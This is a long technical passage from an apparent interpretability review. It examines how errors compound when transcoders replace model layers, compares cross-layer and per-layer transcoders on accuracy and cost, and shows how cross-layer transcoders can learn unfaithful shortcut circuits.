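The adapted model is no longer the model the researcher set out to explain. It is trained to match the original's predictions, but not to compute them in the same way. If a feature at layer 12 drives one at layer 20, part of that connection may run through the adapters and have no counterpart in the original model. This may not matter to a researcher who wants a readable model that performs well, but explaining how the original Llama works would require checking each connection there.

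The adapter results also cannot show how much damage is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues found on Gemma 2 models that higher-rank adapters reliably gave lower loss, and that the adapters were still improving after 15 million tokens of training. The figures of 2.78 and 2.45 nats are therefore what one training procedure achieved, and a longer one might do better.

### Replacing the MLPs of a language model

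The Llama figures may not apply well to transcoders, which do not overwrite the residual stream. The best-known figure for transcoders comes from Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model whose first layer has no MLP, then replaced all 17 MLPs at once. Attention and normalization ran as usual on the distorted residual stream. The transcoders ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features in total. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test tokens.

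Smaller cross-layer transcoders matched less often, and so did per-layer transcoders when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs by total number of features. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure and identify the test prompts as text from the Pile, a large public collection.

As described earlier, the test tokens are all ones that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Since the original is always right on these tokens, the 50% agreement is also the replacement model's accuracy on them. It isn't an estimate of agreement on ordinary text. The filter removes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often. It also removes tokens that the original gets wrong, and the models might agree less often on those because many have several plausible continuations.

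The match rate can be low even when each transcoder looks accurate on its own. Suppose each of the 17 replacements independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, and no later replacement restored a token that an earlier one had changed. The top token would then be unchanged after all 17 replacements in about 50% of cases ($0.96^{17}$). This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a later error can reverse an earlier change.

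The match rate also counts small and large changes equally. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and the runner-up's rises from 0.35 to 0.38, that counts as one mismatch, though the loss grows by only 0.08 nats. A mismatch in which the correct token falls from 0.75 to 0.05 counts the same, but the loss grows by 2.7 nats.

### Early and late layers in vision transformers

Experiments on image models give more detail about which layers cause the damage. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* CLIP's image half is a 12-layer transformer that treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class name whose vector is closest to this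 one.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the original model's activations, with 128 active features per token. They then replaced progressively longer blocks of consecutive layers, each ending at the last layer. The table gives classification accuracy in percent for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which uses large patches, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two image collections with 100 classes each.

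| Layers replaced (numbered 0 to 11) | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| 10 and 11 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| 7 to 11 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| 3 to 11 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five MLPs barely changed accuracy. Also replacing those in layers 3 to 6 lowered it by 3 to 7 points, and replacing those in the first three layers as well lowered it by a further 2 to 6. COCO, a third collection, showed the same pattern with a smaller drop, from 43.12% to about 39% with all 12 MLPs replaced. With every layer and token replaced, cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse than per-layer ones on all three collections, the reverse of their ranking in Anthropic's model.

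Each block contains the previous one, so this experiment avoids one problem with the Llama sets. But each step both replaces more layers and extends the block to earlier ones. Errors from early layers pass through more of the model, and the early MLPs may also matter more or be harder to imitate in ways that affect the output. Comparing layers 0 to 4 with layers 7 to 11, a block of the same size, would help separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their location. It would not show which of these explanations accounts for any effect of location.

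The damage also depends on which tokens go through the transcoders. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs for the class token only, accuracy stayed at the original level. On CIFAR-100, for example, it was 61.40% with per-layer transcoders and 61.74% with cross-layer ones. Replacing the MLPs for only the patches did nearly as much damage as replacing them for every token. The final prediction depends directly on the class token alone, so patch errors can affect it only through attention. The class token receives information from all the patches, and their errors can add up if they point in similar directions. When only the class token has errors, it still receives clean information from the patches at every layer.

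Reconstruction error on clean inputs did not predict these losses well. On the ViT-B/16 version, which uses smaller patches, two cross-layer transcoders explained nearly the same share of the variance on CIFAR-100, about 93.7% averaged over layers. One used JumpReLU thresholds and the other kept the 128 strongest features. When they replaced all layers and tokens, accuracy fell from 65.97% to 62.45% with the JumpReLU transcoder and to 58.82% with the other, about twice the loss. The average may hide differences between layers, or the two dictionaries may respond differently to distorted input, but the clean-input figures cannot distinguish these possibilities.

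A model's predictions can also change without its accuracy falling. With layers 7 to 11 replaced by a cross-layer transcoder, the model classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the original. It must have changed some predictions to do so, which makes it a less exact copy despite its higher accuracy. The transcoders had been trained on the same image collection, so they may have suited its images better than a general-purpose dictionary would.

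### Small errors over repeated runs

*DifFRACT* measured the total drift in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator from Black Forest Labs that turns random noise into an image in four runs, called denoising steps. Each of the generator's early blocks has one MLP for the image and another for the text prompt. The experiment replaced both in the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in all, without error terms. Attention and normalization ran normally. The remaining 41 blocks were unchanged, so the replacement was only partial.

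*DifFRACT* compares the final latents, the lists of numbers that a separate decoder turns into the picture. Over 512 prompts, the average cosine similarity between the original latent and the replacement model's was 0.784, and the mean squared difference was 0.479. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.784 means that the squared length of their difference is

$$2\,(1 - 0.784) = 0.432$$

times the squared length of either one. On clean inputs, the image transcoders left between 4% and 30% of their MLPs' variance unexplained, and the text transcoders about 1% or less. The percentages have different denominators, so they don't give an amplification factor. Still, the final difference is large for parts with these individual errors.

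The pictures look more alike than you would expect from their cosine similarity. The replacement model usually kept the composition, the placement of objects and the style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. That may be good enough for studying why the model draws a cat on a couch, but it would be less useful for studying how it draws fur.

The generator can amplify small errors. When *DifFRACT* freezes attention and normalization and adds error terms, the result should equal the original except for rounding. Using this corrected version only at the last of the four steps gave a mean squared difference of 0.00008. Using it only at the first step gave 0.025, about 300 times as much, because three more steps followed. Rounding errors may differ somewhat between steps, but probably not by that much. Some of the drift in the uncorrected model therefore probably comes from the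 generator's sensitivity to early changes, and more accurate transcoders would reduce this drift only by making those changes smaller.

### The 98.7% agreement in Qwen3-0.6B

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports a result that looks far better than all of these. It uses per-layer transcoders at every MLP to study how Qwen 3 models extract facts about a user, update stored facts and answer questions from them. For the 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters, it reports 98.7% top-token agreement between the replacement model and the original, with a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats. The test used 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 of 150.

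Comparing this with Anthropic's 50% requires knowing whether the transcoders' errors remained in the model. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the distinction. Unlike the full replacement models described so far, a local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back, which restores the original MLP outputs. It should therefore agree with the original model on every prompt, regardless of how good its transcoders are.

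*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* does not specify whether its agreement test kept the original MLP outputs, but its methods suggest that it did. It builds its circuit graphs from a local replacement model with error terms. Its interventions, which it also describes as acting on "the replacement model", compute how much a changed feature would alter the transcoder's output and add only that difference to the original MLP output.

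The small KL divergence also suggests that the 28 replacements were corrected. By a standard inequality, if the divergence is 0.0004 nats, no token's probability can have changed by more than about 1.4 percentage points. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last MLP of CLIP's ViT-B/32 with an uncorrected cross-layer reconstruction, the divergence was between 0.007 and 0.010 nats, around twenty times as high. The models and outputs differ, but it would be surprising if 28 uncorrected replacements did so much less damage than one.

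The transcoders' sparsity is weaker evidence that the replacement included error terms. The 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter models used transcoders with fewer active features, and both reached 98.7% agreement. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models used the standard versions and reached 97.3%. Sparser transcoders would normally do worse if nothing corrected their errors. Error terms should remove that difference, and rounding could explain the few disagreements. However, the models differ in size, and the gap is only two prompts out of 150. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe the transcoders they tested for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as weak, which is hard to reconcile with 97.3% agreement if nothing corrected their errors.

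The main objection is that the prompts may be easy. Each ends partway through a line of structured output, just before a fact, an operation or an answer. If the original model is nearly certain of the next token, a poor replacement can still rank that token first and keep the divergence low. This could explain part of the result, and the published description does not rule it out.

More likely, error terms or original MLP outputs were present, in which case the 98.7% agreement doesn't measure compounding error. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no detectable circuit for extracting facts or answering questions in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it cites the high agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The agreement couldn't rule them out if error terms were present, because an error term supplies whatever the transcoders miss. Rerunning the same 150 prompts without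 the error terms would settle the question.

### Replacing attention as well

The transcoder experiments above keep the original attention weights. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more complete replacement of GPT-2 that uses three kinds of transcoder at every layer. One replaces the MLP. Another replaces the value circuit, which determines what information a head moves between positions. The third replaces the query-key circuit, which determines the attention pattern.

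The query-key transcoder consists of two dictionaries, one that rebuilds the queries and one that rebuilds the keys. Each has about 10 to 20 active features per token, with more in the later layers. For one head, the reconstructed score between a token at position $t$ and an earlier one at position $s$ is

$$\hat S_{t,s} = \frac{\hat q_t \cdot \hat k_s}{8} ,$$

which the head then converts into attention weights as usual. Because the score is a product, it combines the errors of both dictionaries. If $\epsilon_q$ and $\epsilon_k$ are the errors in the query and the key, the error in the score is

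$$S_{t,s} - \hat S_{t,s} = \frac{\hat q_t \cdot \epsilon_k + \epsilon_q \cdot \hat k_s + \epsilon_q \cdot \epsilon_k}{8} .$$

If both reconstructions point in the right direction but are 10% too short, every score is 19% too low. For two positions, scores of 5 and 3 would become 4.05 and 2.43, and the attention weights would change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.83 and 0.17, so the head would spread its attention too evenly.

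When transcoders replace only the MLPs, an attention pattern changes only if the residual stream reaching it is distorted. In nuppal's design, the pattern can be wrong even at the first layer, where the stream is undistorted. The value transcoder then adds another error to the information the head moves. A loss measured on this version of GPT-2 would therefore include errors that are absent from the MLP-only experiments, so a higher loss would not necessarily mean that its MLP transcoders were worse.

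### Why the results do not fit on one scale

The main figures, with the reference point for each, are these:

| Model and source | Parts replaced | Measure | Reference point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues | Stream at 7 of 32 layers | Loss in nats | Above 2.45 with one SAE | 7.83 |
| 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues | All 17 MLPs | Top-token match on selected tokens | 100% | 50% |
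| CLIP ViT-B/32, Chatzoudis and colleagues | All 12 MLPs, per-layer | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% |
| FLUX.1[schnell], *DifFRACT* | 32 MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks | Cosine similarity of latents | 1 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | All 28 MLPs, possibly corrected | Top-token match on memory prompts | 100% | 98.7% |

Leaving aside the Qwen figure, every wide replacement without adapters or error terms changed the output substantially. The Llama and CLIP studies also tested narrower replacements, and inserting a few dictionaries did much less damage than inserting many. The errors do not always destroy the model's behaviour. CLIP still classifies most ImageNet-100 images correctly with every MLP replaced, and FLUX still draws recognizable versions of the same pictures.

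CLIP keeps 87% of its accuracy after replacement and Anthropic's language model keeps 50% of its top tokens, but this doesn't show that CLIP tolerates replacement better, because the tests differ in difficulty. CLIP chooses among 100 classes, and an image can stay in the right class even after its vector changes a lot. The language model chooses from a whole vocabulary, and it was tested on tokens selected because the original model was unsure of them. With the same transcoders, it would score higher on easier tokens.

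Match rates and cosines also need a lower reference point, such as the result of the same test with every MLP's output replaced by its average. The transcoders' 50% match rate on Anthropic's test tokens would be a small achievement if that averaged model matched the original on 40% of them, but a large one if it matched on 2%. For FLUX, the cosine between images from two unrelated prompts would provide a lower reference point.

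The experiments also differ in how much of the computation they replace and how sparse the replacements are. FLUX's image transcoders had between 82 and 605 active features per token, depending on the layer, while each of Llama's SAEs had 50. Damage may therefore be lower in one experiment only because more features were allowed to be active.

Even within one model, two replacement methods can rank differently depending on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the MLPs' own most active neurons plus a trained linear correction on Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but the corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less.

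## Cross-layer transcoders and their effect on accumulated error

In a replacement model built from per-layer transcoders, each layer must re-encode any information that has to last through many layers, and every encoder after the first reads a residual stream that earlier errors have distorted. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs fewer of these encoding steps because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The design grew out of crosscoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues then used a CLT to replace all the MLPs of a language model.

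### The architecture and its training loss

A CLT has one encoder per layer. The encoder at layer $\ell$ reads the stream $x_\ell$ just before the MLP and computes the feature activations

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell).$$

Up to this point it works like a per-layer transcoder. The difference is in the reconstruction, which adds up contributions from the features of layer $\ell$ and of every earlier layer:

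$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k .$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions that the features of layer $k$ write at layer $\ell$. Each feature has one activation per token and a separate direction for each layer it writes to. For example, a feature at layer 3 with an activation of 2 adds twice its layer-3 direction to the output at layer 3, twice its layer-4 direction to the output at layer 4, and so on to the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

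Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error, added up over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 .$$

The second is a sparsity penalty over the $N$ features of every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big).$$

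Here $d_i^\ell$ is the vector made by joining all the directions that feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ writes. The tanh function rises steeply, then levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the tanh levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for each active feature.

Under this penalty, a feature that writes to many layers is penalized much less than separate features that each write to one. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has length 3, so with $c = 1$ the penalty is $\tanh(3)$, or about 1.0. For nine separate features that each write to one layer, the total penalty would be $9\tanh(1)$, or about 6.9. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried adding the lengths instead of joining the vectors, which would give 9 instead of 3 in this example.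 The spread of active features over the layers hardly changed, perhaps because tanh levels off, making $\tanh(3)$ and $\tanh(9)$ almost equal.

All the inputs $x_\ell$ and targets $y_\ell$ come from the original model, so compounded errors never enter the loss, even though the layers are trained jointly. A poor reconstruction at layer 12 can alter the encoder at layer 3, because layer 3's features contribute to that reconstruction, but the encoder at layer 12 never trains on a stream that contains layer 3's errors. If CLTs resist compounding, the resistance must therefore come from the way features write across layers.

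### Why fewer readings could reduce the error

In many models, the residual stream tends to grow exponentially in length from layer to layer, so any part that stays the same size, such as the part that represents "Copenhagen", becomes weaker after normalization at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model and suggest that a model must therefore keep amplifying any information it still needs. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification with a new feature at each layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of it with one feature.

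Suppose the stream contains a signal of strength 1.0, and each of the next six MLPs adds 20% of the strength it reads, so the signal ends at $1.2^6 = 2.99$. Per-layer transcoders read the signal six times, once for each addition. A CLT feature reads it once, before the first addition, and writes all six additions in proportion to that reading. The table gives the final error for three kinds of mistake.

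| Mistake | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| An error of 0.1 enters after the first addition | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The first reading is 10% too low | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Every reading is 10% too low | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The CLT does better in the first case because none of its later additions depend on the distorted signal. It does worse in the second because one bad reading makes all six of its additions too small, while the per-layer transcoders read the signal again at the next layer. A CLT's errors at different layers can therefore share a cause and point in the same direction, and errors that did so added up fastest in the earlier twelve-layer example.

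Thresholds create a similar tradeoff. In the per-layer chain, any of the six features can fall below its threshold, which weakens the signal and may keep the next feature from activating too. The CLT feature has only one threshold to clear, but if it falls short, all six of its additions are lost.

The first row also assumes that the original MLPs would amplify the error. In that case, the CLT's failure to respond adds an error to the recursion that happens to cancel part of the propagated error. Where later layers would instead have corrected the error, as Lee and colleagues observed in GPT-2, a CLT feature cannot help correct it because its outputs to those layers are already set.

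CLTs can reduce the number of places where errors compound, but they don't stop errors from compounding. They help only with information that persists across layers. A feature that first becomes active at layer 12 reads a residual stream containing the errors of the eleven layers below it, just as a per-layer feature would. Attention also runs on the distorted stream.

### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate amplification with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should continue with "Denmark". They compared attribution graphs, which show the direct effects among features, input tokens and possible outputs on one prompt. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, features at layer 1 replace that whole path and connect to a Denmark feature at layer 8.

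In graphs of a capital analogy, the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. The average weights paths by their influence on the output. Paths were also shorter with the CLT across a larger set of ordinary text prompts.

Long chains of features accumulate error and are also harder for a researcher to trace. If the dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, the path back to the input breaks there. A CLT removes most of the links in these chains, but it may remove too many. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this reinforcement. If it occurs in the original model, the CLT has skipped part of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders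 are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes this risk partly to common sparsity penalties.

Shorter paths are evidence that a CLT re-encodes information less often, but they don't measure accumulated error, because the graphs come from the local replacement model, where reconstruction errors cannot compound.

### Reconstruction error in the largest dictionaries

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and left about 11.5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. An average of 88 features were active per token across all 17 MLPs, or about five new features per layer, although a late layer can also draw on features from every layer before it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in 2024, the largest CLT had 30 million features, left 21.7% of the variance unexplained and had an average of 235 active features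 per token.

As the dictionaries grew, error fell in both models, while $L_0$ stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. But Haiku, the larger model, remained harder to reconstruct, even though its dictionary had three times as many features, with more than twice as many active, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens rather than 3 billion.

CLTs had lower error than per-layer transcoders in the 18-layer model, and their features scored higher on automated interpretability tests. The comparison favours CLTs because Ameisen and colleagues matched the dictionaries by number of features, and a CLT feature has many more parameters. $L_0$ also favours CLTs because it counts each feature only once, however many layers the feature writes to.

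The lower error also makes it hard to tell why the full replacement model matched top tokens better with CLTs. They may have let less error compound or simply introduced less error at each layer. A fair test would choose a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with equal errors on clean inputs, then run both with errors propagating. The closest evidence comes from perturbing models that have error terms. Discrepancies grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer models, even though those models were more accurate one layer after the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the shorter paths through a CLT may be the reason. The result fits the idea that CLTs slow compounding, but the difference was small.

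### The cost of the extra decoders

A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers in which the first comes no later than the second. With 17 layers, the first layer writes to 17 outputs, the next to 16, and so on, which gives

$$17 + 16 + \dots + 1 = \frac{17 \times 18}{2} = 153$$

decoder matrices. Per-layer transcoders need 17, so the CLT needs nine times as many. Both have 17 encoders, and if all the matrices are the same size the CLT has five times as many parameters in total. The ratio grows with depth:

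| MLP layers covered | Decoders, per-layer | Decoders, CLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 17 | 153 | 9 |
| 26 (Gemma 2 2B) | 26 | 351 | 13.5 |
| 36 (Qwen 3 8B) | 36 | 666 | 18.5 |
| 42 (Gemma 2 9B) | 42 | 903 | 21.5 |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations and about 3,844 hours.

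The first estimate is easy to check by counting parameters. A feature in the 2B model has one encoder vector and, on average, about 13 decoder vectors, each with 2,304 entries, so two million features have about 65 billion parameters. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training on a billion tokens takes about $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features have only two vectors per feature, so they would need about a seventh of the compute and take about 30 hours.

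A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more parameters per feature than per-layer transcoders, but it may need fewer features, so the parameter count per feature doesn't settle which design performs better for its cost. In the 17-MLP case, a CLT with 2 million features has as many parameters as per-layer transcoders with 10 million. Ameisen and colleagues report that, at equal training cost, CLTs did better on some metrics and about equally well on others. They also say that per-layer transcoders can still yield useful findings and that other groups may find them easier to build or cheaper.

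That comparison used dense computation, which multiplies by every decoder column even though nearly all the activations are zero. Skipping the zeros helps CLTs more because decoders account for more of their computation. Zhuo and colleagues skipped them for Qwen 3 8B and also reduced the data exchanged between chips, which cut a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds.

Sparse computation saves time but doesn't reduce the dictionary's parameter count. With 32,768 features at each of 36 layers, the CLT has about 94 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as the model it describes. The per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have five times as many features per layer, but would need only about 48 billion parameters for the same model.

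The training data also takes up a lot of storage. Each token of Qwen 3 8B produces 36 MLP inputs and 36 outputs with 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. Zhuo and colleagues used 3.2 billion tokens, whose activations would fill nearly two petabytes, so they generated activations during training and kept only a small buffer. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library for training CLTs that compresses stored activations instead. Storing each number in eight bits takes up to 3.6 times less space, but the compression alone introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Per-layer transcoders for a whole model need the same data in total, but a researcher can train them one layer at a time.

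### CLTs trained by other groups

Other groups began training CLTs on open models soon after Anthropic published the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Goodfire concluded from its replication that CLTs can find interesting structure with little human guidance, though it saw hints that different sparse replacements break down the same mechanism in different ways. The open library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs from either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders.

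Zhuo and colleagues give the most detailed public account of reconstruction error in a CLT at this scale. With ten active features in every layer, error was by far the highest in the middle layers. Their own method keeps the total at 360 features per token but selects them jointly across layers, so the number per layer can vary. Most of layers 10 to 22 then received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. The overall error fell only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%.

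The gain was small, but the new allocation confirms that the CLT relies heavily on its long-range connections. The last layer had less than one feature of its own, yet its error was still below about 6%, so features from earlier layers must have supplied much of its output. The new allocation also moved some of the error towards the end of the model, where it has fewer layers to grow through. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. But layers 15 to 19, which started with errors above 40%, improved by at most 1.6 percentage points, so a great deal of error still enters in the middle of the model.

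The same paper compares its method with a CLT that uses JumpReLU, as Anthropic's does. The JumpReLU CLT left 32.17% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features, and 41% of its features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% for the new method. The JumpReLU CLT was trained with a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's, so its results may be due more to that training recipe than to JumpReLU.

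Making the CLT larger reduces error slowly. Over the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of features reduced the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features. They measured these errors on clean inputs and compared only different kinds of CLT, so we can't tell from their results whether per-layer transcoders would have done worse or how much error would build up over all 36 layers.

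Some researchers have trained CLTs on only part of a model to reduce compute. *Chessformer* (2026) trained one on two neighbouring layers of a chess model, partly for this reason and partly because those layers seemed the most interpretable. It reports a reconstruction error of 1.6%. With only two layers, a feature can save at most one re-encoding, so the low error is weak evidence about how error compounds in a deep model.

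Results outside language are mixed. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applied CLTs to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and recovered 82% to 89% of its original performance. In CLIP, however, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that CLTs did slightly worse than per-layer transcoders when all the MLPs were replaced for every token. CLIP has only 12 layers, so a CLT may have fewer long chains to shorten.

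Bushnaq and colleagues also found that CLTs gave no special protection against compounding error. They trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then replaced all four MLPs. Both kinds, when trained on clean inputs, added far more loss when their inputs contained errors from other transcoders. A mismatch between training and evaluation inputs made the added loss 3 to 20 times as large, depending on the dictionary and the test.

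That experiment provides limited evidence about Anthropic's CLTs for two reasons. It covered only four layers, which leaves little room for errors to amplify from one layer to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained their dictionaries to preserve the model's final predictions, while Anthropic trained its dictionaries to match the output of every MLP. When dictionaries only have to preserve the final predictions, an error at one layer can offset an error at another, and these errors may stop cancelling when the inputs change.

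## How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model takes

A CLT may be accurate partly because its early features can supply the result of a long computation directly to a later layer, skipping the intermediate steps. This avoids the error that would build up over those steps, but it also makes the circuit look shallower than the computation the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* develops this objection. It calls a circuit faithful if the features presented as causes match the intermediate computations that a researcher would find by ablating (switching off) parts of the original model.

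### A network with a known circuit

The clearest evidence comes from a tiny network whose weights the researchers chose by hand, so they knew in advance which circuit a good explanation should find. It computes

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d),$$

where each input is $+1$ for true or $-1$ for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLPs, in layers 0 and 1, and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

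$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

For $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1 and the expression is true. Changing $d$ to 1 makes $g$ 0, so $i$ is 0 too. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere.

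The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using about two active features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Only eight layer-0 features were ever active, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four matched the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four detected a pair of equal inputs and cancelled whatever the first four had wrongly added.

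Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept its two steps. The inputs $a$ to $d$ are still in the stream at layer 1, so the transcoder there could have read them directly, but it read only $e$ to $h$. Like the real neuron, it was active only on the four true inputs.

Ablating the real layer-1 neuron leaves nothing to write to $i$, so the network can no longer evaluate the expression. Yet the CLT has no active feature in that layer. Cutting the connection between the layers shows that the neuron depends on layer 0's output, rather than computing $i$ directly from $a$ to $d$ in parallel with layer 0. Erasing $e$ from the stream on the true input above reduces the neuron's input to $0+0+1+0-1=0$, and $i$ falls to 0. The CLT still gives $i=1$, because its active features read only the original inputs at layer 0.

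The XOR example also weakens a common reason for trusting transcoders. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because it has to match the model's residual stream after every step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. The CLT in the example matches the stream after both layers, but it computes the second state from the original input instead of from the first state. Matching the stream at every layer therefore doesn't force a CLT to take the same steps as the model.

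### Why the training loss allows it

The sparsity penalty described earlier grows with a feature's joint length, the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one, so an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of 2 rather than 4. If its activation and the constant inside the tanh are both 1, its penalty is only 0.20 higher than if it wrote to one layer, whereas each new feature at a later layer would add the full 0.76. Under a TopK rule that only counts active features, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

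Shallow computations often need many more features than deep ones, but the sparsity penalty doesn't discourage this because it applies only to active features. Suppose the network had to check ten XOR pairs instead of two. The two-step method would need 21 neurons, and 11 of them would be active on any true input. A lookup table would need 1,024 features, one for each way of making the expression true, but only one would be active at a time. The lookup table is therefore sparser, and only the size of the dictionary could rule it out. In the original example, 32 features per layer are more than enough for 16 inputs. A real language model has far more possible inputs than any dictionary has features, so shortcuts may be practical only for combinations that come up often.

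Per-layer transcoders can also learn such tables, within a single layer. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input number. He repeated one data point, with ones in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The original layer processes each number separately, but the transcoder learned a single feature that detected the whole point and produced the whole answer, so one active feature replaced three. This required both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity. A 2025 research review by Lindsey and colleagues describes a possible case in real models. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but transcoder circuits for addition contain features for particular combinations of inputs.

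The joint length was a deliberate choice. In their 2024 work on crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues found that it gave a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the total number of active features than adding up the lengths for each layer. They also warned that the causal description from a cross-layer dictionary probably differs from the model's actual causal structure. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues use one dictionary to describe two models, and report that adding the lengths separately encourages features that belong to only one model, while a joint length does not. By analogy, a joint length does little to encourage features specific to one layer in a CLT.

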